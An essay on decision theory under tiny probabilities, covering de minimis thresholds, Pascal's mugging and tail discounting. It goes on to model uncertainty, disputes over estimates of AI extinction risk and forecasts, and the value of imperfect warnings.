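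A tiny risk can dominate a decision even when nobody has made a threat. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* describes someone choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. A war would be so bad that this possibility could outweigh distance and prices, which should decide the choice.

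People often defend maximising expected utility by pointing out that over many choices, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this defence can fail when probabilities are tiny. In one example, Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Heads will bring humanity enormous bliss, while tails will bring everyone fifty years of agony. The chance that the coin will ever land on heads is one in a googolplex, a number with far too many digits to write down. If the bliss is great enough, accepting has the higher expected utility every time. But accepting every time is practically certain to lead to a billion years of agony, so the likely long-run result is a reason against maximising expected utility in this case.

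### Where to draw the line

Nicolaus's uncle, Jakob Bernoulli, wanted magistrates to decide how probable something must be to be treated as certain. In a passage that Neugebauer (2010) quotes in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, he suggested 99/100 or 999/1000, which would mean ignoring a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, which he thought healthy men of that age ignored. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row.

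Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, so someone using it could ignore much more likely outcomes. They would value the St Petersburg game at about 6.5 coins, whereas someone using Monton's threshold would value it at about 25, more than Bernoulli thought any sensible person would pay.

Regulators have usually chosen thresholds in between. Adler (2007) surveyed American practice in *Why De Minimis?* and found that the most common threshold was one in a million. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if it added less than this to a heavily exposed person's lifetime chance of cancer. The Food and Drug Administration used the same figure for some food additives. The workplace safety regulator was more lenient and did not regulate a carcinogen if exposure over an entire career added well below 1 in 1,000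 to a worker's risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission aimed to keep the average nearby resident's yearly chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident to about 1 in 2 million.

Adler, a law professor, argues that officials with unlimited time and perfect reasoning would not need such thresholds. An outcome should count for less as it becomes less probable, but it should never suddenly stop counting. Real officials are short of time, so a threshold may be a useful shortcut. But Adler thinks nobody has found a good way to tell which shortcuts save enough work to make up for the mistakes they cause. Renzo faced the same difficulty and couldn't calculate which possibilities to leave out without first considering them.

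### Splitting risks and adding them up

Smith describes someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000, the chance of releasing asbestos is too high to ignore. But the chance of releasing each kind is only 1 in 20,000, so someone who lists the two separately may ignore both.

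With enough detail, any risk can be split into possibilities that each fall below the threshold. If a roof has a 10 percent chance of leaking, the leak might start in any of 2,000 places, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. Good outcomes can be split in the same way, and if every outcome falls below the threshold, the rule leaves nothing to compare. A defender of cut-offs therefore has to explain which descriptions of outcomes the threshold should apply to.

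Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, offer a repair they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. Someone using it ranks all the outcomes from worst to best instead of checking each one separately. They ignore an outcome at the bad end only if the total probability of everything at least that bad is below the threshold, and they do the same at the good end. The chance of something as bad as asbestos dust is 1 in 10,000 however many colours it comes in, so the owner can't ignore it.

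Tail discounting doesn't help when the risks belong to separate decisions. The man of 56 who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today can use the same reasoning tomorrow. If the risk stays the same, he has about a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year and a 31 percent chance within ten, so he should make a will. The threshold seemed reasonable because a day is short and few precautions are worth taking for one day.

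Small risks can also add up across people. If a food additive gave each of 330 million Americans an extra one in a million chance of cancer, it would cause about 330 cases. In *Against the de minimis principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a threshold could lead us to ignore even a person's certain death. Suppose a policy will kill exactly one of a million people, chosen at random. Someone is certain to die, but a threshold applied to each person's risk could ignore the death because each risk is only one in a million.

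One remedy is to apply the threshold to the combined risk across all the people or all the days, but then the man must consider his whole life before he can ignore today's danger, and a regulator must consider every hazard and everyone exposed to it. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore or be unusable by ordinary people with limited time and information.

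Their objection is much weaker against a threshold as low as Monton's. Someone who faced a separate 1 in 2 quadrillion danger every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 800,000 chance of ever being harmed. A lower threshold is safer to use, but it lets people ignore fewer real dangers.

### Ladders, coins and circles

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ignoring every risk below some cut-off permits people to choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. Suppose two ladders cost the same and work equally well, except that one will collapse in some extremely rare conditions. If the chance of those conditions is below the cut-off, a person who ignores them has no reason to prefer the sound ladder.

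Smith, who defends a cut-off based on something other than probability, has two replies. One is to accept the result, since anyone who may ignore the rare conditions may treat the ladders as equally good. The other is to use expected utility to break ties, so that the buyer must choose the sound ladder. I see no reason for a defender to prefer the first reply, because the second changes the view so little. The tie-breaker doesn't apply if the flawed ladder is a penny cheaper, so the buyer may then save the penny and ignore the possible collapse, as a cut-off is supposed to permit.

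A more serious problem is that someone who ignores small chances can be exploited through a series of trades. Suppose Ana ignores chances below 1 percent and is about to toss a coin. If it lands tails, she gets nothing. If it lands heads, she can choose between £100 and a ticket with a 1.5 percent chance of winning £1 million. On heads she would choose the ticket, which is worth £15,000 on average. But before the toss, her chance of winning the million is only 0.75 percent, so she ignores it and prefers the chance of getting £100.

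A dealer now offers to remove the ticket from the choice for £1. Ana accepts because she knows she would otherwise pick the ticket. She ends up with £99 on heads and a loss of £1 on tails. If she had chosen the £100 herself, she would have had £100 on heads and lost nothing on tails, so she is £1 worse off either way.

Ana gets nothing on tails whether she prefers the ticket or the £100, so it is strange that the possibility of tails reverses her preference. Critics of Buchak's theory of risk complain of a similar inconsistency. Ana could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to take the £100 and sticking to it, but on heads she would have to turn down a ticket she values far more. Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. With a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, nobody is likely to lose money this way, though the inconsistency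 remains.

In some lotteries every outcome is improbable. A person plainly shouldn't ignore them all, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a precise procedure for deciding which outcomes to keep. Cibinel (2023) argues that any such procedure, including tail discounting, either favours tiny chances of enormous prizes, which the cut-off was meant to prevent, or produces circular preferences, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That person might pay to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money. Cibinel also argues that letting the threshold vary with the context does not solve the problem.

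### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith avoids some of these problems by using normality instead of probability to decide what to ignore. He calls an outcome abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that usually takes 20 minutes takes much longer, there must be a reason, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If a poker opponent beats your three of a kind, she was lucky, but her win needs no special explanation. On Smith's theory, people may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes when making a decision and weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual.

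In Smith's main example, a friend has a headache and needs painkillers. Most people would drive to the pharmacy, despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by picking a revolver at random from a huge collection in which only one has a bullet, pointing it at an innocent person and pulling the trigger, even if this were less likely to kill someone. A fatal crash would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but a shot from the revolver would not, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could as easily have been in that one. So Smith's rule never permits anyone to ignore the bullet in Russian roulette, however many chambers there are.

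Someone who cares only about how many people die may reply that the revolver is safer. There are other reasons not to point a gun at somebody, so the example doesn't prove that normality is what matters.

On this theory, splitting an outcome into parts doesn't make it ignorable. "Blue or brown asbestos" needs only as much explanation as whichever colour needs less. So if the owner can't ignore asbestos, there is at least one colour the owner can't ignore.

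Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the theory would let people ignore abnormal but serious dangers, such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies that whether a high level is abnormal depends on the evidence. Knowing that radon levels are usually low is not enough to make a high level abnormal. If someone had tested the materials thoroughly and found nothing, a high level would need explaining, and people might then ignore the possibility of one. Similarly, someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the chance that they have Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but finding a bite could change that.

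Most earthquake swarms end without a disaster, but that is a statistic, like the average radon level, and does not by itself make a disaster abnormal. Smith's theory therefore helps the "most likely fine" argument less than it first appears to.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek also thinks that we can't decide what to ignore from probability alone. He imagines a warlord who offers, for some pocket change, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord, but not a man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what we know about the world, while the magic would contradict it. Kaczmarek would let people ignore only "outlandish" possibilities, meaning those that could happen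 only if a worldview they hardly believe were true.

### The price of having no cut-off

Giving up cut-offs and counting every possibility also has problems, as Beckstead and Thomas show. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1 percent chance of not working. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

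| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement. But someone who accepts them all has given up a certain year for a practically worthless ticket, and will almost certainly die at once. There are three ways to respond:

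- A reckless theory approves of the whole series. For any certain good, it prefers a tiny enough chance of something better, provided that the prize is large enough.
- A timid theory rejects some trade, and so refuses to accept a slightly smaller chance of a prize however much larger the prize becomes.
- A non-transitive theory approves of each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. On such a theory, a series of improvements can end somewhere no better than where it began.

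Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of these features. Expected utility theory is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. For disasters, it would then imply that a thousand years of certain misery is better than a one in a trillion chance of some much longer period of misery. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than every finite good.

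Tail discounting is timid, yet it still permits gambles that will almost certainly fail. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, someone who valued every year equally would accept the first 9,205 trades, leaving a 1 in 9,993 chance of living. They would then refuse the next trade, even though it would multiply the years by ten and lower the chance only to 1 in 10,003. Under the same threshold, a 1 in 9,993 chance of a sprained ankle would matter more than a 1 in 10,003 chance of killing everyone on Earth.

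A theory can also be timid without a cut-off, by putting an upper limit on value, as Cramer did with money. Beckstead and Thomas think this is much less plausible for lives. If the suffering of 10 billion people is close to the limit of how bad things can be, spreading it to vastly more people makes things almost no worse. Under such a theory, it could then be worth taking a 50 percent chance of that extra suffering in return for a 50 percent chance of giving one person a second enjoyable day.

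Defenders of cut-offs can therefore fairly answer that their critics face paradoxes too. But the paradoxes depend on tiny probabilities, enormous values or both. Beckstead and Thomas note that tail discounting tends to agree with expected value when probabilities are moderate.

### How far is 10 percent from a cut-off?

A 10 percent risk is far above nearly every threshold that anyone has proposed:

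| Source of the threshold | Probability | How many times larger a 10 percent risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 | 1 in 32 | 3.2 |
| Jakob Bernoulli | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| American limits for many carcinogens | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 200 trillion |

The 1 percent that the Australian High Court mentioned in *Malec* is also ten times too low. The threshold closest to 10 percent comes from a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Cramer in 1728. Someone who pays 20 coins to play the St Petersburg game has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3.1 percent) of winning more than that. Bernoulli reasoned that a person who refuses to pay 20 coins must be treating this chance as zero. The superforecasters' 3 percent forecast for coronavirus cases would fall just below this threshold.

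But Bernoulli was working out what such a person must be assuming, and did not claim to have found the right threshold. He thought nobody could set an exact one, since there is no good reason to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 99. He was also writing about missing a prize, which leaves the player no worse off than before.

Neugebauer tested Bernoulli's idea by asking people what they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum lengths. Allowing more than six tails in a row did not raise what they would pay, and he concluded that they ignored outcomes with a chance of 1 in 64 (about 1.6 percent) or less. If he is right, people ignore chances this small in a coin game, but that is not evidence that they should, especially when they could lose their homes.

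Engineers sometimes use higher cut-offs. According to Adler, they have built many American levees to withstand a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and building codes often require a building to survive any earthquake up to one expected about once in 475 years. The chance of a stronger earthquake is about 10 percent over 50 years, so a cut-off can reach 10 percent if the period is long enough. But this cut-off only determines how strong to make the building. Making it stronger would cost more, and the people inside can still buy insurance and learn what to do in an earthquake.

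The arguments for a cut-off don't apply to a 10 percent risk either. Someone who faces 20 independent 10 percent risks has an 88 percent chance of suffering at least one, whereas Satan's coin will almost certainly never land on heads. The mugger's threat matters only if billions of lives are at stake, but a 10 percent chance of losing one house is worth taking seriously. Similarly, a surgeon wouldn't expect a patient to dismiss a 10 percent chance of dying during an operation as too unlikely to matter.

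Some people call concern about human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, Pascalian. They may be thinking of a probability other than the chance of disaster. They may doubt that the future will contain the vast numbers of people that some arguments assume, or that one person's efforts will make any difference. Either probability could be tiny even if the chance of disaster is 10 percent.

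Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of a flood, which a wall would prevent, and one resident's vote has a one in a million chance of deciding whether to build it. The chance that this vote saves the town is one in 10 million. If every resident skipped the vote for that reason, the town would not build the wall. The resident may have better things to do than campaign for the wall, but the flood is still a serious danger.

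Kaczmarek's rule doesn't cover a 10 percent risk, because it applies to outlandish possibilities, which people hardly believe could happen. Smith's rule might, because it sets no upper limit on the probability of what may be ignored. He imagines an earthquake-damaged building whose roof will fall if any one of its 20 supports fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be abnormal. If each support has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the roof will fall is almost 10 percent. It rises to 64 percent if each support has a 5 percent chance of failing.

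Abnormality does not add up in the way that probabilities do. A collapse needs no more explanation than the failure of a single support, so Smith's theory could allow someone to move in without considering the risk of collapse. He could set a stricter threshold for this case, but admits that doing so without an independent reason would seem ad hoc. He does not recommend moving in, and leaves the roof as an unsolved problem for his theory.

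## What follows when the probability itself is in doubt?

The engineers who tested the damaged roof had a failure rate for each support, but nobody has a failure rate for a technology that doesn't exist yet. People disagree about whether this ignorance should make them more or less worried.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea that it would help bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

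Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, so he too thought people would probably survive, but he objected to inferring this from uncertainty.

### Cowen's best case

Cowen's essay is better than that summary suggests. He expects a lot of harmful disruption and never writes that everything will be fine, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the harm. He also supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

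He also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, saying that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most Americans have lived their whole lives in relative safety and without radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. A country that held back would face the upheaval without AI's benefits, which might include help against other dangers, and could leave China to take the lead.

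This kind of argument is reasonable, because a precaution is worth only as much as the loss it prevents. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if companies go on developing AI and 4 percent if they stop. Stopping then removes only one percentage point of risk, and the benefits of AI might outweigh that. If stopping would instead reduce the chance to 1 percent, it would remove four points.

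But Cowen's argument also depends on predictions. He has to know that the calm is ending, that countries won't agree to slow down together, and that AI will help with other dangers more than it adds to them. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, it is hard to see how he can know these things. Agnosticism by itself supports waiting as much as going ahead.

Cowen also warns that people who keep arguing about the distant future may grow gloomier without learning anything, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society would adapt. He especially distrusts arguments with many parts. If an argument has nine steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, there is only a 13 percent chance that they are all correct. That is a good reason to lower an estimate, but a 13 percent chance of disaster is still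 serious, and disaster could also come in a way the argument left out.

### What "nobody knows" could mean

Alexander couldn't work out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three guesses. One is that Cowen might be relying on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. Alexander replies that one could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. He says that choosing between these comparisons requires a justification, and he doesn't claim that his own is the right one.

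Even the hundred inventions are weaker evidence than they look, for the same reasons the shipowner's safe voyages are. If each invention had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, people would still have had about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of surviving them all.

Or Cowen might be counting scenarios. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship, 100 miles long, on its way to Earth. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, and someone could list a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is that they kill everyone. This doesn't make the chance of being killed 1 percent, because the possibilities are not equally likely or equally specific. The owner who divided asbestos into blue and brown made much the same mistake. If every specific future is unlikely, that includes the good ones, so the risk depends on the total probability of the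 bad ones. If 12 of 100 equally likely futures end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 12 percent.

Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did. This guess is the least fair of the three readings, because someone who thought the risk was zero would have little reason to pay for alignment research.

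Cowen seems to put the burden of proof on the people who are worried. According to a description of a podcast interview that he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom over a risk that is "far from certain". Losing freedom is a real harm, and it can greatly raise how likely a disaster must be to justify action. But precautions can still make sense when a disaster is far from certain, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

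Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a flaw. He says that if you know nothing about a claim, such as whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 percent. But someone equally ignorant could divide the possibilities into greeblic, slightly greeblic and not greeblic, and give each a third. The probability depends on how they divide the possibilities, which was also the problem with the list of aliens. Alexander doesn't use this rule for AI. He says he reached 33 percent by thinking about the question a lot, and he wants Cowen to give a number too, because "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent.

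### Averaging over several models

Doubt about an estimate can make a danger look larger or smaller. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a catastrophe should usually become less worried on learning that their reasoning is unreliable, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million should become more worried. The second person's estimate can be only slightly too high, but it could be far too low.

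Philosophers call doubt about which way of estimating a probability is the right one model uncertainty. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a model that gives a 0.01 percent risk of disaster, and gives the remaining 1 percent to a model that puts the risk at 30 percent:

| Model | Confidence in it | Risk if it is right | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 99 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0099 percent |
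| Alarming | 1 percent | 30 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Both together | 100 percent | | About 0.31 percent |

The total is about 31 times the reassuring model's figure, even though that model is almost certainly right. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 0.1 percent, someone who relies only on the reassuring model will wrongly turn it down.

In a simple example, someone picks one of 100 urns at random and draws a ball from it. Each urn holds 10,000 balls. In 99 of the urns one ball is black, and in the last one 3,000 are. The chosen urn very probably has only one black ball, which would make the chance of drawing black 0.01 percent. But 3,099 of the million balls are black, so the overall chance is about 0.31 percent.

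Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, accuses some critics of ignoring this uncertainty. He says they work out which model is most likely to be right, then calculate the expected value as if it were certainly right. He has since called this the "best model fallacy". It is step 2 of the "most likely fine" argument, applied to a model instead of an outcome.

People can also make this mistake with a range of estimates. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But he warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is this wide, and preferred to show that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 4 percent. The risk is then probably far below 3 percent, but the average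 is about 1.7 percent, and that is the number to compare with an action threshold. The range is still useful because it shows how much we could learn by finding out which figure is right.

In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, people disagreed about whether to combine estimates with a simple mean or with the geometric mean of their odds, which roughly averages their orders of magnitude. The choice can greatly change the result. For the two models in the table, weighted 99 to 1, the geometric method gives a risk of only about 0.011 percent. The urn example shows that this can't be right for someone whose weights are the probabilities that each model is correct. The geometric method is easier to defend for combining several people's opinions, when nobody supposes that exactly one of them is right.

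The weights should change as evidence comes in. If the risks in the table are yearly, ten years without a disaster would reduce the alarming model's weight from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent and the combined risk to just under 0.02 percent a year. But years without a disaster before anyone has built a dangerous technology are not evidence that it will be safe.

A harder problem arises when people can't give the models definite weights. If someone can say only that the alarming model should get a weight between 0 and 1 percent, the combined risk is between 0.01 and 0.31 percent. The 0.1 percent threshold falls inside that range, so averaging doesn't settle whether to take the precaution. One of Chappell's readers made the related objection that his argument is no answer to people with imprecise expectations about the far future.

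### Chappell and Thorstad

Chappell's best-known target is an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Suppose every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive another four centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average only to five, because the danger would return in the next century. So for someone who expects the same risk in every century, preventing extinction now is worth one extra century on average, which is a great deal but not the vast future some philosophers hope to protect.

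The answer changes if we live in what Thorstad and others call a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall and stay very low. If it fell to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one, removing this century's 20 percent risk would add 20,000 centuries on average. Thorstad argued that this hypothesis is probably false, and that a high level of risk may therefore be a reason to doubt that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

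Chappell replies that showing the hypothesis is probably false isn't enough to show that the stakes are low. If someone has a 1 percent credence in this version of the hypothesis and 99 percent in a constant risk, removing this century's risk adds about 201 centuries on average (0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 1). Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell allows one exception, for cases where an equally credible possibility with the opposite value cancels out the unlikely one.

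In December 2025 Thorstad answered that people have to justify such probabilities with arguments. Anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes and assign it a probability of 1 percent. His example is the "time of carols", a future in which captors make everybody listen to Christmas carols forever. He probably wouldn't object to giving that future a probability below 1 in 10^100. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God, has the same problem, because people can name other gods who would punish that belief. Thorstad thinks the remedy is to argue about which claims are plausible, since people could go on naming new ones forever.

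He adds that strong claims about the distant future usually deserve tiny probabilities, because many of them contradict one another and so can't all have a substantial chance of being true. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that make the future most valuable combine the claims that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 10^15.

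This defense also becomes weaker when an argument uses it for several doubtful claims. If an argument needs four such claims, and each has a 1 percent chance given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 100 million. Four more such claims would bring the chance below even Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Chappell thinks this misreads him. He was explaining how expected value works, and used 1 percent as an illustration for people who find the hypothesis at least that credible. He accepts that someone may sincerely give it a negligible probability, as he does with the threats in Pascal's mugging. But Thorstad called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which does not come close to showing that it has almost no chance of being true. Chappell also thinks that anyone who wants to change another person's mind must offer arguments,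 not only those who take the hypothesis seriously, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with.

Thorstad responded that his academic readers already understand uncertainty and can decide for themselves how improbable the hypothesis is. He reports that most of them are more dismissive of it than he is. He doesn't publish his own probabilities because he hasn't argued for them.

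Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad doesn't really dispute it. The open question is how much credence the time of perils hypothesis deserves, and neither of them settles it by saying the other has the burden of proof. The carols are a poor comparison because people want to survive and will presumably keep trying to reduce the risk, while hardly anyone wants to force carols on everyone forever. There are also many ways for risk to fall and stay low, and counting only the most detailed versions makes the hypothesis look less likely than it is. But these points don't justify a credence of 1 percent.

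A reader of Chappell's post objected that Chappell's side was the overconfident one, because anyone who expects a very long future must think the risk per century will eventually become minute. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall quite gradually, to 1 in 50 in the fiftieth century and 1 in 1,000 in the thousandth, and the expected length of the future would still be infinite. But that expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. At those rates, humanity would survive for an average of only about 14 of the next million centuries. The reader may have given up too soon, unless later centuries contain far more people or the risk falls faster.

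Much of this matters only to people who want to protect a vast future. If 8 billion people face a 0.31 percent risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths is about 25 million, not counting future generations. That is enough to justify many precautions whether or not we live in a time of perils.

### Can governments use the estimates?

The weighted average still needs a probability for each outcome. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use any of the available estimates for AI extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of past accidents, but AI extinction has no close precedent. Astronomers can combine physics with observations of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has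 such a theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it. That leaves forecasters' personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

The judgments certainly differ. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament in 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants tried to persuade one another. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

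| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds. These figures date from 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence of how widely informed people can disagree than of what they think now.

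A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimate of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

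Some people suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the exaggeration is. Small probabilities are also hard to test, but that doesn't help someone who is sure that the risk is one in a million, because nobody can check that figure either.

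Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent by 28 January and to 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. News reports in those weeks ranged from President Biden's statement that an invasion was a "distinct possibility" to a headline saying that it would not happen.

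The example shows that numbers can convey a growing danger better than words. It gives much less reason to trust a figure for extinction from AI, because the forecasters had seen many wars and could watch Russia's troops gathering. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts that people can check, such as those of benchmark results or changes in employment.

Their strongest argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and forecasters' strong feelings are a poor one. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. But companies that build a dangerous technology also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Someone who might die because a reassuring estimate was wrong could fairly ask why the government relied on that estimate.

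Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether their preferred policies would still be good ones if the risk turned out to be high.

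A government can make some decisions without settling the dispute over the estimates. Suppose one measure would be worth its cost if the risk were above 0.1 percent, another above 2 percent and a third above 20 percent, after allowing for how much of the risk each would remove. Based on the tournament's medians, both groups should support the first measure and oppose the third. They would disagree only about the second, so that is the decision better evidence about the risk could change.

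## How much thought and effort does a less likely disaster deserve?

Better evidence about a danger can be worth paying for even when a precaution against it is not. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of losing £100, and a £20 precaution would prevent the loss. Under the cost-loss rule, the firm should not buy the precaution, because the expected loss is only £10. But if the firm could get a reliable warning in time, it could pay the £20 only when the loss was coming. Its expected cost would then be 0.1 × £20 = £2, which is £8 less than doing nothing, so the warning is worth up to £8.

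People who say that a danger isn't worth acting on often stop thinking about it as well. This firm would be right not to buy the precaution today, but it should keep watching the danger.

### What a warning is worth

*Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems* (Van Houtven, 2024) gives general formulas for the value of a perfect warning. Let p be the probability of the loss L, and C the cost of a precaution that prevents it. If p is below the action threshold, the firm would do nothing without a warning, so the warning is worth p(L − C). If p is above the threshold, the firm would take the precaution every time without a warning, so the warning is worth (1 − p)C because it avoids needless precautions.

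| Chance of losing £100 | Best choice without a warning | Value of a perfect warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Do nothing | £0.80 |
| 10 percent | Do nothing | £8 |
| 20 percent | Either | £16 |
| 50 percent | Take the precaution | £10 |
| 90 percent | Take the precaution | £2 |

The warning is worth four times as much when the chance of disaster is 10 percent as when it is 90 percent, because at 90 percent the firm should take the precaution even without a warning. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites proofs that in several simple models of a choice between two options, information is worth most to someone who is torn between them. Bickel cautions that few rules about the value of information hold in general.

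No real warning is perfect. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville calls a perfect one a "Cassandra machine", after the woman in Greek myth who always foresaw the future. Its value is easy to calculate and is the most any real warning could be worth, so the firm can reject any warning system that costs more than £8 without studying its accuracy.

If the system caught 80 percent of losses and gave a false alarm on 10 percent of the occasions when no loss was coming, it would save 0.1 × 0.8 × £80 = £6.40 and waste 0.9 × 0.1 × £20 = £1.80, so it would be worth £4.60. If it gave false alarms on more than about 36 percent of the safe occasions, the firm would do better to ignore it.

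People easily overrate a mediocre test. In Bickel's example, an oil company is considering a well that has a 69 percent chance of making money and would make $10 million on average. Knowing the well's true value before drilling would be worth almost $4 million. By Bickel's formula, a survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value is worth only about $0.8 million to a company that cares about average profit, because it would seldom give the company enough reason to change its mind. Someone who assumed that a correlation of 0.5 made the survey half as good as knowing the true value would think it was worth $2 million.

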